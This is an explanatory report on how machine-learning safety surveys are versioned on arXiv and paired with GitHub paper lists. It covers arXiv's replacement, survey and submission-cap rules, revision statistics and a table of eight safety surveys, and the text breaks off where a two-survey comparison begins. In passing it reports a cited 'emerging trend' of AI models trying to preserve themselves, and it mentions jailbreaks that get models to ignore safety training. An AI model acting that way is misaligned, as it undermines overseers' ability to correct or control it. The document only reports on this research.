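# Versioned arXiv surveys and curated GitHub paper lists in machine learning safety

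## What these surveys and lists are

A survey, or review, is a paper that organises and summarises other papers on a subject. Researchers in machine learning safety, which studies how AI systems can do harm and how to prevent it, put many of their surveys on arXiv, a free online archive of research papers where authors can replace a text with a newer version. Many survey authors also keep a paper list on GitHub, a site for sharing software. The list is a web page of links to papers, sorted by topic, and its keepers can add papers at any time. Some lists don't accompany a survey.

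Much of this material is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of it covers alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and some covers interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

### What a survey does

A survey saves its readers a search, but its writers may also have to define the subject first. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) defines safety as developing, deploying and using language models responsibly, so as to avoid both intended and unintended harm. It distinguishes safety from security, which is the defence of the systems themselves against hacking or data theft. The distinction is slightly blurred in practice, since the survey treats jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, as a safety problem.

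The survey lists twelve conferences among its main sources, along with preprint sites. It gives some of its search keywords, including "AI Safety" and "AI Risks" for the whole field and narrower terms such as "Misinformation" for single topics. It also includes technical reports and blog posts from AI companies, and policy documents from governments and international organisations. Its account of the search doesn't say when the search ended, so a reader has to guess from the date of the survey.

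The survey groups the work it covers under four kinds of risk: models whose behaviour departs from human values, attacks on models, misuse by people, and dangers from systems that act on their own. Each is divided into narrower topics. The first covers social bias, privacy, toxicity and ethics, and the part on toxicity, for example, defines it and describes methods for reducing and measuring it. The survey then covers four related subjects, including interpretability and governance. The conclusion starts on page 94.

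No search engine does that sorting, and different authors do it differently. In *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) cover much of the same material under different categories. They name four aims for an aligned system (robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality) and divide the research in two. "Forward alignment" means training systems to be aligned, and "backward alignment" means gathering evidence on whether the training worked and governing the systems accordingly. They place interpretability in backward alignment, as a way of checking a system, while Shi and colleagues treat it as a related subject outside the four main risk areas. Neither placement is a mistake, but students who learned the field from only one of these surveys would draw its borders differently depending on which one they read.

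Survey authors also criticize earlier surveys, since they need to justify writing a new one. Shi and colleagues discuss a 2024 survey by Cui and others that sorts risks by the part of the system where they arise: the input, the model, the attached tools or the output. They object that this scheme leaves out catastrophic misuse and robustness to attack, and that the survey offers no specific proposals on governance. A survey is therefore partly a claim about which papers belong together and which questions matter, and new papers can make that claim look wrong as well as incomplete.

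Both teams write for outsiders as well as specialists. Ji and colleagues call their survey "beginner-friendly", and Shi and colleagues want policymakers among their readers. Newcomers are much less likely than specialists to notice that a section is two years out of date.

### arXiv and its versions

arXiv (pronounced "archive") holds more than three million papers in physics, mathematics, computer science and related subjects. The physicist Paul Ginsparg founded it in 1991, and it spent decades at Cornell University before becoming an independent nonprofit in 2026. Volunteer moderators check that a submission fits its category and has some scholarly value. They do not arrange peer review, in which other experts examine a paper in detail before publication.

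A paper that its authors share ahead of peer review is a preprint. Speed is the main attraction. Authors who submit to a traditional journal often wait half a year or more for publication, as Scientific American noted in *ArXiv.org Reaches a Milestone and a Reckoning*. A survey that took that route alone would be at least six months behind its subject on the day it came out. (Surveys in computer science must now pass peer review before arXiv will take them, so this advantage has shrunk.)

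Versioning is the arXiv feature that matters most for surveys. When authors submit a revised text, which arXiv calls a replacement, arXiv stores it as v2 and keeps v1. Later revisions become v3, v4, and so on. Each version has a date, and the title and author list can differ between versions. arXiv's help page *Submission Version Availability* describes every public version as a permanent part of the scientific record, which nobody may remove.

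Every paper on arXiv has an identifying number, called the base identifier. The number alone opens the newest version, while the number followed by "v1" always opens the first. Each arXiv record also has a comments field, where authors can describe their changes in free text. Some surveys are also published in a journal, conference or book series, and this text, the journal edition, may not exactly match any arXiv version.

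### GitHub and its lists

GitHub's users are mostly programmers. The site runs on Git, a program that tracks changes in text files such as paper lists. The site's vocabulary comes from software, and GitHub defines most of it in a public glossary.

| Term | Meaning on GitHub | On a paper list |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | A project's folder, with the revision history of every file in it | The home of the list and any supporting files |
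| README | The text file that GitHub shows on the repository's front page | Usually the list itself |
| Commit | One recorded change, with its author and time | A new paper, a repaired link, a renamed heading |
| Issue | A suggestion, task or question, which anyone can post on a public repository | A request to add a paper |
| Pull request | A proposed change to the files, which the repository's collaborators accept or reject | A finished entry from an outsider |
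| Star | A user's public bookmark | A rough sign of how many people took an interest |

The person who manages a repository is its maintainer.

A README is meant to tell visitors what a project does, why it is useful and where to get help, as GitHub's *About the repository README file* explains. *The appropriation of GitHub for curation* (Wu et al., 2017) describes how programmers repurposed the file to list links to good resources, grouped under headings and each with a short description. Many such lists have "awesome" in their names, following a convention that began in 2014. Safety researchers adopted both the practice and the name.

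Git records changes to a list line by line, so a reader can find out when a paper was added and who added it. arXiv stores the whole text of each version, so a reader who wants to know what changed between v2 and v3 has to compare them or hope that the authors described the changes in the comments field. The number of commits is not a reliable measure of whether a list is current, because ten commits may add ten papers or correct ten typing errors. The changes that matter to a reader are content updates, which add, remove or reclassify papers or alter a claim.

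Stars are even less of a guide. According to GitHub's *Saving repositories with stars*, many of the site's rankings depend on them, so a list with many stars is easy to find. But a star stays until the user who gave it removes it, so a list can still look popular long after its maintainer has lost interest.

A long list may also not display in full, because GitHub cuts off a README after 500 KiB, roughly half a million characters of plain English. Some maintainers keep only a selection on the front page and move the full list into separate files by topic. A visitor who reads only the front page may mistake a short list of classics for the whole collection.

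### Four ways to combine them

Surveys and lists come in four arrangements, which differ in how much readers can see and what authors can update without rewriting the survey.

Some surveys have no accompanying paper list. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveys failures in the safety evaluation of language models. Its search record and screening documents are available on request from the corresponding author, and its data statement does not mention a public list. Authors can update such a survey only by revising the text and submitting a new version.

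Other surveys have a companion list, a paper list that the survey's authors maintain. Shi and colleagues link to theirs, a GitHub repository, in the abstract of their survey. They can add a paper to the list in minutes without revising the survey, so the list can come to include papers that the survey never discusses and perhaps has no category for.

A third arrangement pairs the survey with a website. Ji and colleagues run one with tutorials, blog posts and collections of papers. A website suits teaching material better than a README does, but it usually lacks a public history of changes, so it is harder for outsiders to tell when anyone last updated it.

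The fourth is the standalone list, which has no accompanying survey. *Awesome LLM-Safety* (ydyjya, 2023) collects papers, talks and articles on language-model safety under headings such as privacy, jailbreaks and defences. The list began in October 2023 and had 1,137 GitHub stars by the end of January 2025. The tables on its front page give each paper's date, institution, place of publication and title, but not its findings. This makes the list easy to extend and leaves little in it that later research could prove wrong, but readers have to open the papers to learn anything from them.

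In practice, these arrangements overlap. Surveys appear as entries on standalone lists, and lists link to other lists. *Awesome LLM-Safety* includes an entry for itself under most of its headings.

### Why a survey goes out of date

arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was a record, and it works out at about 1,360 a day. Two years earlier the flow was half as large: Kat Boboris of arXiv (Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*) gives 20,569 for September 2024.

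Those totals cover every subject on arXiv, and artificial intelligence has grown much faster than the rest. 闻乐 (2026), a writer for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, doubling about every nine months. Safety papers make up only part of that category, and many are filed elsewhere, under language, machine learning or computer security, but safety research has probably grown too.

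More papers do not mean proportionally more findings. 闻乐 also reports arXiv's complaint about thin papers of narrow scope and "salami" papers, in which authors split one piece of research into several submissions. A survey that omits a thousand such papers may miss little. But people want surveys to sort the literature, and sorting becomes more valuable as the number of papers grows. That growth therefore increases demand for surveys and also makes each one go out of date faster.

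Missing papers are the most visible sign of age. The categories can also date, when a new line of research fits under none of the headings or under two of them, and so can the wording. Ji and colleagues, in a text dated February 2024, describe the undesirable behaviour of "current cutting-edge AI systems", and Shi and colleagues, at the end of that year, write of an "emerging trend" towards models that try to preserve themselves. A reader two years later has to check the date to know which systems "current" and "emerging" refer to. Definitions and well-established results last longer, so an old survey can still be a decent introduction to a subject even if it is a poor guide to the latest work.

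A list is easier to update than a survey, because adding a paper does not require reconsidering an argument. Revising a survey properly means reading the new papers, deciding where they belong, and sometimes changing the survey's categories to fit them. This takes a lot of work, and authors get less credit for a second version than for a new paper.

Authors and maintainers nevertheless promise updates. Ji and colleagues wrote on the first page of their February 2024 text that they would continually update the survey, and ydyjya tells visitors that *Awesome LLM-Safety* is "constantly updated". Readers still need to know how often the updates actually come, whether they change the content or only the formatting, who does the work, and whether anyone takes over when that person stops. Anyone who cites a survey must also work out which text the citation points to if the survey has had five versions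 and a journal edition.

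## How arXiv admits, stores and announces a revised survey

Surveys of language-model safety research usually belong in arXiv's computer science section. Since 31 October 2025, that section has had a stricter rule for surveys than for research papers. It considers a survey only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted it. arXiv announced the rule in a blog post, *Attention Authors*, and also applied it to position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results.

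### Getting a survey accepted

arXiv's main reason was volume. It said that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and that language models had made papers without new results quick and easy to write. Surveys are especially exposed to this. A research paper needs an experiment or a proof, while the raw material of a survey is other people's papers, which a language model can find and summarise in minutes.

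arXiv presented the rule as firmer enforcement of an existing practice, and there is something to that. Its founder had described the practice years earlier. Ginsparg (2017), in *Preprint Déjà Vu*, a set of questions and answers about arXiv, put literature reviews among the manuscripts on which moderators made subjective decisions, depending on whether they thought researchers would be interested. He added that moderators in different subjects had slightly different policies. So a moderator could always turn a survey away. But authors didn't need anyone else's approval first, and now they do.

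Authors must send documentation of peer review with a survey. arXiv warned that surveys without it would "likely" be rejected, which leaves moderators some room for exceptions. Peer review doesn't guarantee acceptance, since arXiv may decline papers that journals have already published. Surveys that have passed peer review can still get in, however, so Gault (2026), a reporter for the technology site 404 Media, overstated the rule in writing that arXiv had "stopped accepting" review articles in computer science. Filing a survey under another subject, such as statistics, doesn't reliably avoid the rule, because moderators can move a paper to the category where they think it belongs.

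One objection is that the rule hurts people early in their careers. A survey is often among the first things a doctoral student writes, and a preprint can help its author long before a journal's decision. Ginsparg wrote that when his department made initial hires, candidates' recent preprints were a better guide to their next few years than their older journal publications. A preprint's date also proves who published first. A student who has to wait six months for a journal goes without both benefits, while an established researcher has other papers to show. Gault reports that since January 2026 new authors have also needed an endorsement from someone who already publishes on arXiv, whereas an academic email address used to be enough.

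Unlimited surveys also have a drawback for students. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, so other people's papers can wait for days or weeks. That delay is still much shorter than a journal's, so the rule probably does more harm than good to a student with a good survey. Readers may benefit more, if the rule spares them a dozen weak surveys for every useful one.

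Avasthi (2026), an advocate of open science, objects on principle. In a blog post that Claude helped to draft, Avasthi argues that champions of open science are accidentally building journals, because they add filters whenever AI makes them nervous. That description is fair for surveys, since arXiv still doesn't referee them itself but now relies on people who do.

### The cap on new papers

On 1 October 2026 arXiv began limiting each submitter, in every subject, to two new papers per calendar month. Submitters may also have no more than three active submissions at a time, a limit that had existed since 2024 according to theHigherGeometer (2026), who summarised the terms on Mastodon. theHigherGeometer also noted that rejected papers count towards the monthly limit but papers submitted by a co-author do not. Because the monthly limit applies only to the person who submits the paper, telescoper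 (2026), an astronomy blogger, expected large collaborations to get round it by having different members submit. Co-authors on a long survey could easily do the same.

Boboris, announcing the cap for arXiv, explained that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators restrained the few submitters who far exceeded it. AI tools have removed that limit. arXiv calls the cap a "stopgap" while it works out what to expect of authors who use these tools and improves its moderation. Submissions in September 2026 alone produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Avasthi replies that the cap ties the pace of science to the hours volunteers can spare, when that pace should depend on how much science people are doing.

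The cap of two submissions a month matters less for surveys than the peer-review rule, because few people write three surveys in a month without heavy use of AI. But a new survey counts toward the same cap as an author's research papers, even if arXiv rejects it.

### Whether the two rules cover replacements

Anyone updating a survey already on arXiv needs to know whether these rules also apply to new versions. The day after the cap began, telescoper wondered whether it covered replacements and could not find the answer in arXiv's FAQ.

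arXiv's moderation rules do answer it. They set the limit of two a month for "new submissions" and give replacements a separate limit, one a week after version 5. An author can therefore revise several old surveys in a month and still submit two new papers. The rules are less clear about the limit of three active submissions, since they don't say whether a replacement that is waiting for a moderator takes up one of the three places.

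The peer-review rule is harder to interpret because its wording doesn't settle whether it covers revised versions. It applies to review articles "before being considered for submission", which most people would take to mean new papers, but arXiv also uses "submission" for replacements and withdrawals. The help page *Submission Version Availability* has the phrase "replacement or withdrawal submission". Another help page, *Availability of submissions*, lists replacements among the items that arXiv processes for announcement, and warns that all submissions are subject to moderation. A moderator could therefore, in principle, ask for proof of peer review before accepting the fourth version of a survey from 2023.

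Replacements seem more likely to be exempt. arXiv complained about the number of new surveys, and it instructs authors who regularly update a review to post new versions, without mentioning peer review. If so, the rule favors teams that posted a survey before November 2025. They can keep adding material that no referee has seen, while a newcomer with a better survey must first get it accepted by a journal or conference. Authors can also add unrefereed material to a survey that arXiv admits under the new rule, and a reader who sees the journal's name on the arXiv record may assume that the referees read everything.

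### How authors make a new version

To revise a survey, an author selects "Replace" on their arXiv user page and submits the full new text. The new text becomes the next version, dated to when the author completes the submission.

Authors must submit a new version to correct a survey, even if they change only the comments field, because an undated change would appear to be as old as the previous version, according to the help page *To replace an article*. The exceptions are the journal reference, the DOI (a permanent identifier for a published paper) and the report number, which authors can add at any time, for example after a journal publishes the survey.

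Authors can correct a submission before 14:00 US Eastern time on the day they submit it without creating another version or delaying the announcement. They can still make changes after 14:00, until the paper is announced, but this delays the announcement. The time from Friday at 14:00 to Monday at 14:00 counts as one day, so authors have the weekend to reread the title and abstract.

arXiv adopted this system because an earlier, looser one caused trouble. From the start, Ginsparg explains, authors could update a paper and keep its identifier. But new material could then appear under an old date, and if authors corrected or removed something, other people's references to it were left "dangling", pointing at a passage that no longer existed. Keeping every dated version was meant to solve both problems. Ginsparg notes that Wikipedia later did the same.

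Both problems are worse for surveys than for most papers. Revisions to a research paper mainly correct it, while revisions to a survey add material, sometimes for years. Suppose a survey posted in 2023 gains a section in 2026 on a kind of attack discovered in 2025. Without dated versions, the survey would seem to have described the attack two years before its discovery. If the revision also cut a section on privacy and the old version weren't available, every paper that cited the survey for that section would refer readers to something they couldn't find. Keeping old versions solves this only for readers who think to open them, since a citation that doesn't name a version leads to the newest text.

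The newest version of a paper may also be less complete than an earlier one. arXiv lets authors post related works as versions of one paper, including expanded editions, condensed editions for different readers, and translations. If a team posts a 100-page survey and then a 20-page summary as the next version, the base identifier will lead to the summary. Authors can also split a long survey in two. arXiv's practice is for one of the shorter works to replace the original under the old identifier, while the other gets a new identifier. A reader who follows an old citation may then reach the half without the cited material.

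### The comments field

Authors can use the comments field to prevent this sort of confusion. In *To replace an article*, arXiv advises them to give a reason for each replacement, because many changes are minor but readers who find no explanation "will generally assume the worst". The examples on that page are short: added references, corrected typing errors, and a revised argument in section 3 with the results unchanged. Authors can also use the field to explain how the versions differ, for instance that v1 is the long text, v2 a summary and v3 the journal's text with extra data.

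The examples suit research papers better than surveys. When a revised physics paper carries the comment "added references", readers can safely assume that its findings are the same. In a survey the references are a large part of the content, and the same comment could mean three new papers or three hundred. Readers also can't tell from it whether the authors changed their categories or conclusions to fit the new papers, which is what a returning reader most needs to know. A more useful comment would name the sections that changed and give the new cut-off date, the date up to which the authors searched for papers. arXiv does not advise authors to include either.

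Authors who write a comment for a new version must also copy in anything they want to keep from the old one, because arXiv warns that the old comments "will be lost" otherwise. If they describe only the latest changes each time, the comment on the newest version will omit all earlier revisions.

### Withdrawing a survey

Authors who no longer stand by a survey can withdraw it but cannot delete it. Withdrawing it creates a new version that shows the authors' reason and has no text to download. Earlier versions remain publicly available. For example, if a team withdraws a survey after v3, the withdrawal becomes v4. The base identifier then leads to the withdrawal notice, but a link to v2 still leads to the full text of that version.

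Authors sometimes withdraw a paper because they have merged it with another, not because it contains an error. Under arXiv's practice, authors who combine two short papers into a longer one post the long text as a replacement for one of the two and withdraw the other, with a note that gives the identifier of the merged paper. A team could combine separate surveys of jailbreaks and jailbreak defences in this way, and the note would direct readers of the withdrawn survey to the combined one.

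arXiv can also act by itself, but it rarely does. Ginsparg wrote that administrators had replaced fraudulent papers with withdrawal notices "a handful of times", and that retractions and corrections prompted by moderators affected fewer than 0.1% of submissions. Those figures are from the 2010s and concern papers with something wrong in them. A survey that was accurate when its authors wrote it and has simply grown old is not an error of that kind, so readers shouldn't take the absence of a withdrawal notice as a sign that a survey is current.

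### Who hears about a new version

arXiv sends subscribers a daily email of new papers in their subjects, and the mailing also covers replacements. A researcher who reads it can therefore learn that a survey has a new version without having to check. arXiv asks authors to replace a paper no more than once a week, and after version 5 it enforces that as a limit. The weekly limit is generous. No survey team needs to post 52 versions a year.

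A second rule has more effect on authors who keep their surveys up to date. arXiv leaves revisions after version 5 out of its daily emails. It explains in *To replace an article* that this spares subscribers "unnecessary noise". That makes sense for most papers, since a sixth version of a research paper is unlikely to be news, but the sixth version of a regularly updated survey may contain as much new material as the second.

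| Time between versions | Time from v1 to v5, the last version in the emails |
|---|---|
| One month | 4 months |
| Three months | 1 year |
| Six months | 2 years |
| One year | 4 years |

A team that updates its survey monthly therefore drops out of the emails before the survey is half a year old, while one that updates yearly stays in them until the fifth version, four years after the first. Correcting a misspelt name counts toward the five-version limit just as adding a chapter does. Authors who understand the rule have a reason to post their changes in large batches, though the survey then becomes more outdated between versions.

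Readers can also reach a survey without the emails, and the base identifier takes them to the newest version. Some people who found an early version useful would return to the survey but don't know that it has changed. A team with a companion list on GitHub can announce the new version there, but that reaches only people who follow the list.

An arXiv identifier begins with the year and month of the first announcement, so a survey first announced in October 2023 keeps a number starting with 2310 however often its authors revise it. The survey will look three years old to someone scanning a reference list in 2026, even if its authors rewrote half of it the month before.

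### Updating the old survey or posting a new one

This system gives authors a reason to write a new survey instead of revising an old one. A new survey gets an arXiv identifier with the current year and month, is announced as a new paper, and has five versions that will reach subscribers by email. It also adds an entry to each author's publication list, which a sixth version of an old survey does not.

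arXiv has a rule against this. It calls a review to which authors regularly add information a living review, and treats annual updates in the same way. *Submission Version Availability* acknowledges that such updates may interest researchers, but arXiv will accept them only as versions of the original paper, even if the authors posted it several years earlier. A team cannot post "LLM Safety: The 2026 Edition" as a separate paper if it is this year's update of their 2024 survey.

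arXiv handles other kinds of continuing work similarly. Someone who publishes a formal comment on another person's paper gets one identifier for it, and any further exchange with the paper's authors has to take the form of new versions of the comment and the reply, as *Policies for specific content types* sets out. People who make repeated attempts at a famous proof may have to post them as versions of one paper, even when the content changes entirely. In each case arXiv keeps one record of an effort that could otherwise produce a long series of papers.

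The line between an update and a new survey is less clear. Moderators may ask authors to combine similar papers, even ones that share little wording, if the concepts and results are closely related and combining them would help readers. This would cover an annual edition under a new title, but it is harder to apply when a team that surveyed alignment in 2023 wants to survey one branch of it in depth. Copied text is easy to detect. Ginsparg described software that checked each day's new submissions for any overlap of seven or more words with papers already on arXiv, including papers by the same authors. Rewritten paragraphs might pass such a check, but a moderator who knows the field could still recognise the survey.

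Before the autumn of 2025, a team risked little by submitting a revised survey as a new paper, because it could post the text as a replacement if the moderators objected. Now a journal or conference must accept a computer science survey before it can be submitted as new, and the submission counts toward the submitter's limit of two a month even if arXiv rejects it. A replacement doesn't count toward that limit and probably doesn't need peer review. The new rules have therefore made updating an old survey more attractive, although arXiv intended them to solve a different problem. They haven't made updates easier to notice, so teams still have to find their own ways to tell readers about new versions.

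## How often safety surveys are revised

Most computer science papers on arXiv never get a second version, so a safety survey with two versions has been revised more than most, though it may look neglected to a reader who expects constant updates.

### The base rate

*How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2023) counts the versions of computer science papers on arXiv. It compares papers published in a journal or conference with papers that stayed unpublished, and leaves out book chapters.

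| Versions on arXiv | Published papers | Unpublished papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.5% | 73.0% |
| 2 | 22.9% | 17.7% |
| 3 to 5 | 15.5% | 8.3% |
| More than 5 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The sample was 141,961 papers first submitted to arXiv between 2008 and 2017. It ends in 2017 because a paper from 2018 might still have been waiting for a journal's decision. The arXiv records were downloaded in July 2019, so the newest papers had about a year and a half to gain a second version, and the oldest had more than ten years.

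Sorting the papers into the two columns was the hard part. arXiv's own records identified 28.7% of the sample as published. Searching two publication databases for the same title and first author identified another 37.0%. For papers that had changed title, Lin and colleagues trained a language model to match old titles with new ones, which added 11.4%. The model was right for 78% of its test pairs, so some papers are probably in the wrong column.

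Lin and colleagues suggest that published papers may have more versions because repeated revision improves a paper and helps it get accepted, or because authors upload the accepted text to arXiv afterwards. Both explanations are plausible, and the version counts can't distinguish between them. The second matters more for surveys because the accepted text includes changes that referees requested, which may or may not add newer research.

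The figure of 60.5% may be too low. Lin and colleagues left out published papers whose titles had changed and papers with no new arXiv upload after publication. The second rule removes any paper that was posted once as a preprint and then published in a journal. If they applied it to the version counts, as their description suggests, the true share of published papers with a single version is higher.

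The study also suggests that few papers pass version 5 because arXiv leaves later versions out of its daily emails. This may be part of the reason, but the share of papers reaching each version is already falling well before version 5, and few research papers need five rounds of correction. If the emails mattered much, the share should drop suddenly between versions 5 and 6. The study can't show such a drop because it groups versions 3 to 5 together.

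About 77% of the sample was published, so the two columns together imply that roughly 37% of the papers had more than one version. *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions* (Klein, Farb and colleagues, 2018) estimated a similar share, about 35%, for the 1.2 million papers then on arXiv. Its 2016 version gave the same percentage for 1.1 million papers. Among the papers matched to a journal text, 58% had more than one version, which fits Lin and colleagues' finding that published papers have more versions. But more than half of those matched papers came from a single physics journal.

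Both estimates are old. *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (Alsudais, 2026) used a copy of arXiv's records from October 2026 that contained 3,195,172 papers, so more than 60% of the archive has been added since Klein and colleagues made their estimate. Computer science has also changed. The largest category in Lin and colleagues' sample was information theory, with over twice as many papers as machine learning. AI tools may since have raised the share of papers with a second version by making revision easier, or lowered it by adding many quickly written papers that are never revised.

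Anyone could replace these estimates with a current one, using the same records that Alsudais used to count authors. The records also list each paper's versions. They are free to download, and a new copy comes out about once a week. A new count could also separate surveys from other papers, which neither older study did.

### Eight safety surveys

The eight surveys compared here are a convenience sample of well-known and recent titles. The oldest is *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out 18 unsolved problems and more than 200 research questions. The holistic survey by Shi and colleagues followed at the end of 2024.

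Four more surveys date from 2025. *Safety at Scale*, by Ma, Gao and colleagues, covers attacks on large models and defences against them. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* draws on more than 800 papers and covers language models from their training data to their commercial use. *The Scales of Justitia*, by Liu and seven co-authors, reviews methods of safety evaluation. *Alignment and Safety in Large Language Models*, by Lu and 49 co-authors, is 119 pages long.

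The last two are from 2026. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* reviews attempts to work out what happens inside a model and to use the results for alignment. The other is Ulurmak and Kurban's survey of failures in safety evaluation.

An arXiv record lists the date of every version, and the table uses four measures taken from that list:

- **First version** is the date on which the authors submitted v1. The identifier can be misleading here. The interpretability survey has a number that begins with 2602, for February 2026, but its author submitted it on 21 January.
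- **Versions** is the number of versions on the record, including the first.
- **Longest gap** is the largest number of days between one version and the next. A survey with a single version has none.
- **Age** is the number of days from the latest recorded version to 5 December 2026.

For example, the figures in the *Full Stack Safety* row come from four versions, submitted on 22 April, 19 May, 28 May and 9 June 2025. The gaps between them are 27, 9 and 12 days, so the longest is 27 days. The last version was submitted 544 days before 5 December 2026.

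| Survey | First version | Versions | Longest gap (days) | Age (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Foundational Challenges* | 15 April 2024 | 2 | 144 | 820 |
| Shi and colleagues | 23 December 2024 | 1 | none | 712 |
| Ma and colleagues | 2 February 2025 | 6 | 255 | 235 |
| *Full Stack Safety* | 22 April 2025 | 4 | 27 | 544 |
| Liu | 6 June 2025 | 2 | 146 | 401 |
| Lu | 25 July 2025 | 1 | none | 498 |
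| *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* | 21 January 2026 | 1 | none | 318 |
| Ulurmak and Kurban | 29 June 2026 | 1 | none | 159 |

The ages are maximums and the version counts are minimums, because the copies of the records come from different dates and don't include any later versions. The copy for *Foundational Challenges* dates from 6 May 2025, the one for Shi and colleagues from 14 November 2025, and the one for Ma and colleagues from 28 July 2026. *Foundational Challenges* went at least 242 days after its second version without a new one, and Shi and colleagues did not revise their survey for at least 326 days.

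The median age is about 450 days, or 15 months, which is a long time in this field. If submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category kept doubling every nine months, the rate QbitAI reported, monthly submissions would more than triple in that time.

Half of the eight surveys have more than one version, compared with roughly 37% of the older computer science papers. The newer surveys have had less time to be revised, so the comparison isn't quite fair to them. Five of the eight have been on arXiv for about a year and a half, the minimum age in Lin and colleagues' sample, and four of those five have a second version. If surveys were revised as often as other papers, at least four in a random sample of five would have a second version about one time in fifteen.

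This is some evidence that survey authors revise more than other authors, but it is fragile. Lu's survey has one version and misses the cutoff by only seven weeks. Including it makes the result four out of six, which would happen by chance about one time in seven. The sample also isn't random, because well-known surveys are easier to find and their authors probably have more reason to revise them. The table therefore can't give a revision rate for safety surveys in general, though it does show that a survey can have dozens of authors and still have no recorded revision.

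*Foundational Challenges*, *Full Stack Safety* and the surveys by Shi and colleagues and Ma and colleagues were no longer being revised, but their abstracts had not promised updates. Ji and colleagues did advertise continual updates. Shi and colleagues point readers to a companion list on GitHub, but the arXiv version of their survey still dates from December 2024.

### When the revisions came

The eight surveys have ten revisions between them, counting every version after the first. Most came early.

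| Survey | Days from v1 to each later version |
|---|---|
| *Full Stack Safety* | 27, 36, 48 |
| Ma and colleagues | 10, 45, 120, 181, 436 |
| *Foundational Challenges* | 144 |
| Liu | 146 |

Five of the ten revisions came within 48 days of the survey's first version, and nine within about six months. The only later one, the sixth version of *Safety at Scale*, has the same file size as the fifth, to the nearest kilobyte, so it may have changed little. Possibly none of these eight surveys has had a substantial content update after its first six months on arXiv.

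Eight of the ten revisions come from two teams, so the pattern reflects a few people's habits and may not hold for the field. Short observation periods, which can create a false cluster by missing later revisions, explain little of the clustering here. All four revised surveys are at least 18 months old, and the records of *Foundational Challenges* and *Safety at Scale* cover more than a year after the first version.

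Early revisions make sense for reasons unrelated to new research. A survey discusses hundreds of papers, and researchers are likely to notice if it misdescribes their work or leaves it out. They often write in during the first few weeks, when people are sharing the survey. The survey's authors also find mistakes while the material is still fresh in their minds. A year later they may have moved to another project, and a doctoral student who did much of the reading may have left.

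Liu's survey and *Foundational Challenges* may instead have been revised in response to peer review. Each has one revision, after 146 and 144 days respectively, which is about long enough for referees to read a survey and for authors to respond. *Information Fusion* published Liu's survey in a 2026 volume, after the second arXiv version of October 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published a peer-reviewed edition of *Foundational Challenges*. Both files more than doubled in size, from 301 to 708 kilobytes for Liu's survey and from 448 to 1,009 for *Foundational Challenges*, so the revisions probably went beyond spelling corrections.

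But the arXiv records don't give acceptance dates, and two surveys that fit the timing are weak evidence that revisions generally cluster around acceptance. The comments field on Liu's record contains only "20 pages, preprint", with no mention of referees or description of the changes. Lin and colleagues' much larger sample provides better evidence. Published papers in it were almost twice as likely as unpublished ones to have between three and five versions, though it doesn't show how many of the extra versions came after a journal's decision.

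Authors can also revise a paper long after acceptance. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) came out at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. It is a position paper that also reviews research, and it argues that future AI systems could learn to pursue goals that conflict with human interests. Its seventh and eighth versions appeared on arXiv after the conference edition.

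The revisions to Ngo and colleagues' paper were substantive. In the conference abstract, they described the difficulty of aligning "hypothetical" systems. In the newest arXiv abstract, they mention a review of emerging evidence and state that the revised paper includes research published as of early 2025. Adding new evidence is the most useful kind of revision, since three years of experiments can change how seriously a reader takes an argument about what AI systems might do.

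The new abstract gives returning readers a reason to look again and a rough cut-off date. But arXiv's daily emails didn't include either version, because both came after version 5.

### Why version counts overstate updating

*Full Stack Safety* has four versions, but the latest one recorded is 46 days older than the only version of Lu's survey. Its three revisions in seven weeks may well have made it more accurate, but they could not include anything published after June 2025.

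A version count gives a corrected spelling the same weight as a new chapter. When a journal accepts a survey, the authors may upload the approved text as another version. Referees sometimes ask for newer papers, but they also ask for clearer definitions, shorter introductions and different formatting.

Klein and colleagues measured how similar the arXiv versions of papers were to the text that journals published, which gives some idea of how much ordinary revisions change. About 66% of the latest arXiv versions were within 10% of the journal text's length, compared with about 54% of first versions. Authors had therefore often lengthened or shortened their papers between the first version and the last. But a measure based on how often each significant word appears gave fairly similar results for first and last versions, which suggests that most revisions did not change the substance.

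That measure is crude, since changing "works" to "fails" in a key sentence would barely affect it. The papers were also mostly physics, where authors don't usually revise a paper to cover other people's new results, so surveys might change more. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a new version has new content.

File sizes, which every arXiv record lists, aren't a reliable measure of revision either, because one large image can take up more space than fifty pages of text. The file for *Safety at Scale* shrank by more than half between its third and fourth versions, but this doesn't mean that the survey lost half its content. An identical size is more informative than a different one, since adding a section rarely leaves the number of kilobytes unchanged.

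Version counts can also miss real work. A journal edition adds nothing to the count unless the authors upload it to arXiv. For example, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published an edition of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in 2025, which the number of arXiv versions doesn't show. One thorough revision can also be more useful than five small ones, but the five small ones add more to the count.

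The date of a survey's latest version is a better guide to how current it is than the number of versions, and the newest papers in its reference list are a better guide still. The version date is only the latest date at which anything could have been added. A survey dated December 2026 may cover research only up to that spring if its authors spent the summer and autumn correcting it. If the latest version is from 2026 but almost everything it cites is from 2024 or earlier, the authors have probably been correcting the survey without adding newer research.

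## Two surveys followed from first version to journal edition

Finding out what authors change when they revise a survey requires comparing the texts. *AI Alignment*, by Ji and colleagues, and *Safety at Scale*, by Ma and colleagues, are two well-known safety surveys that suit this comparison because each has six arXiv versions and a journal edition.

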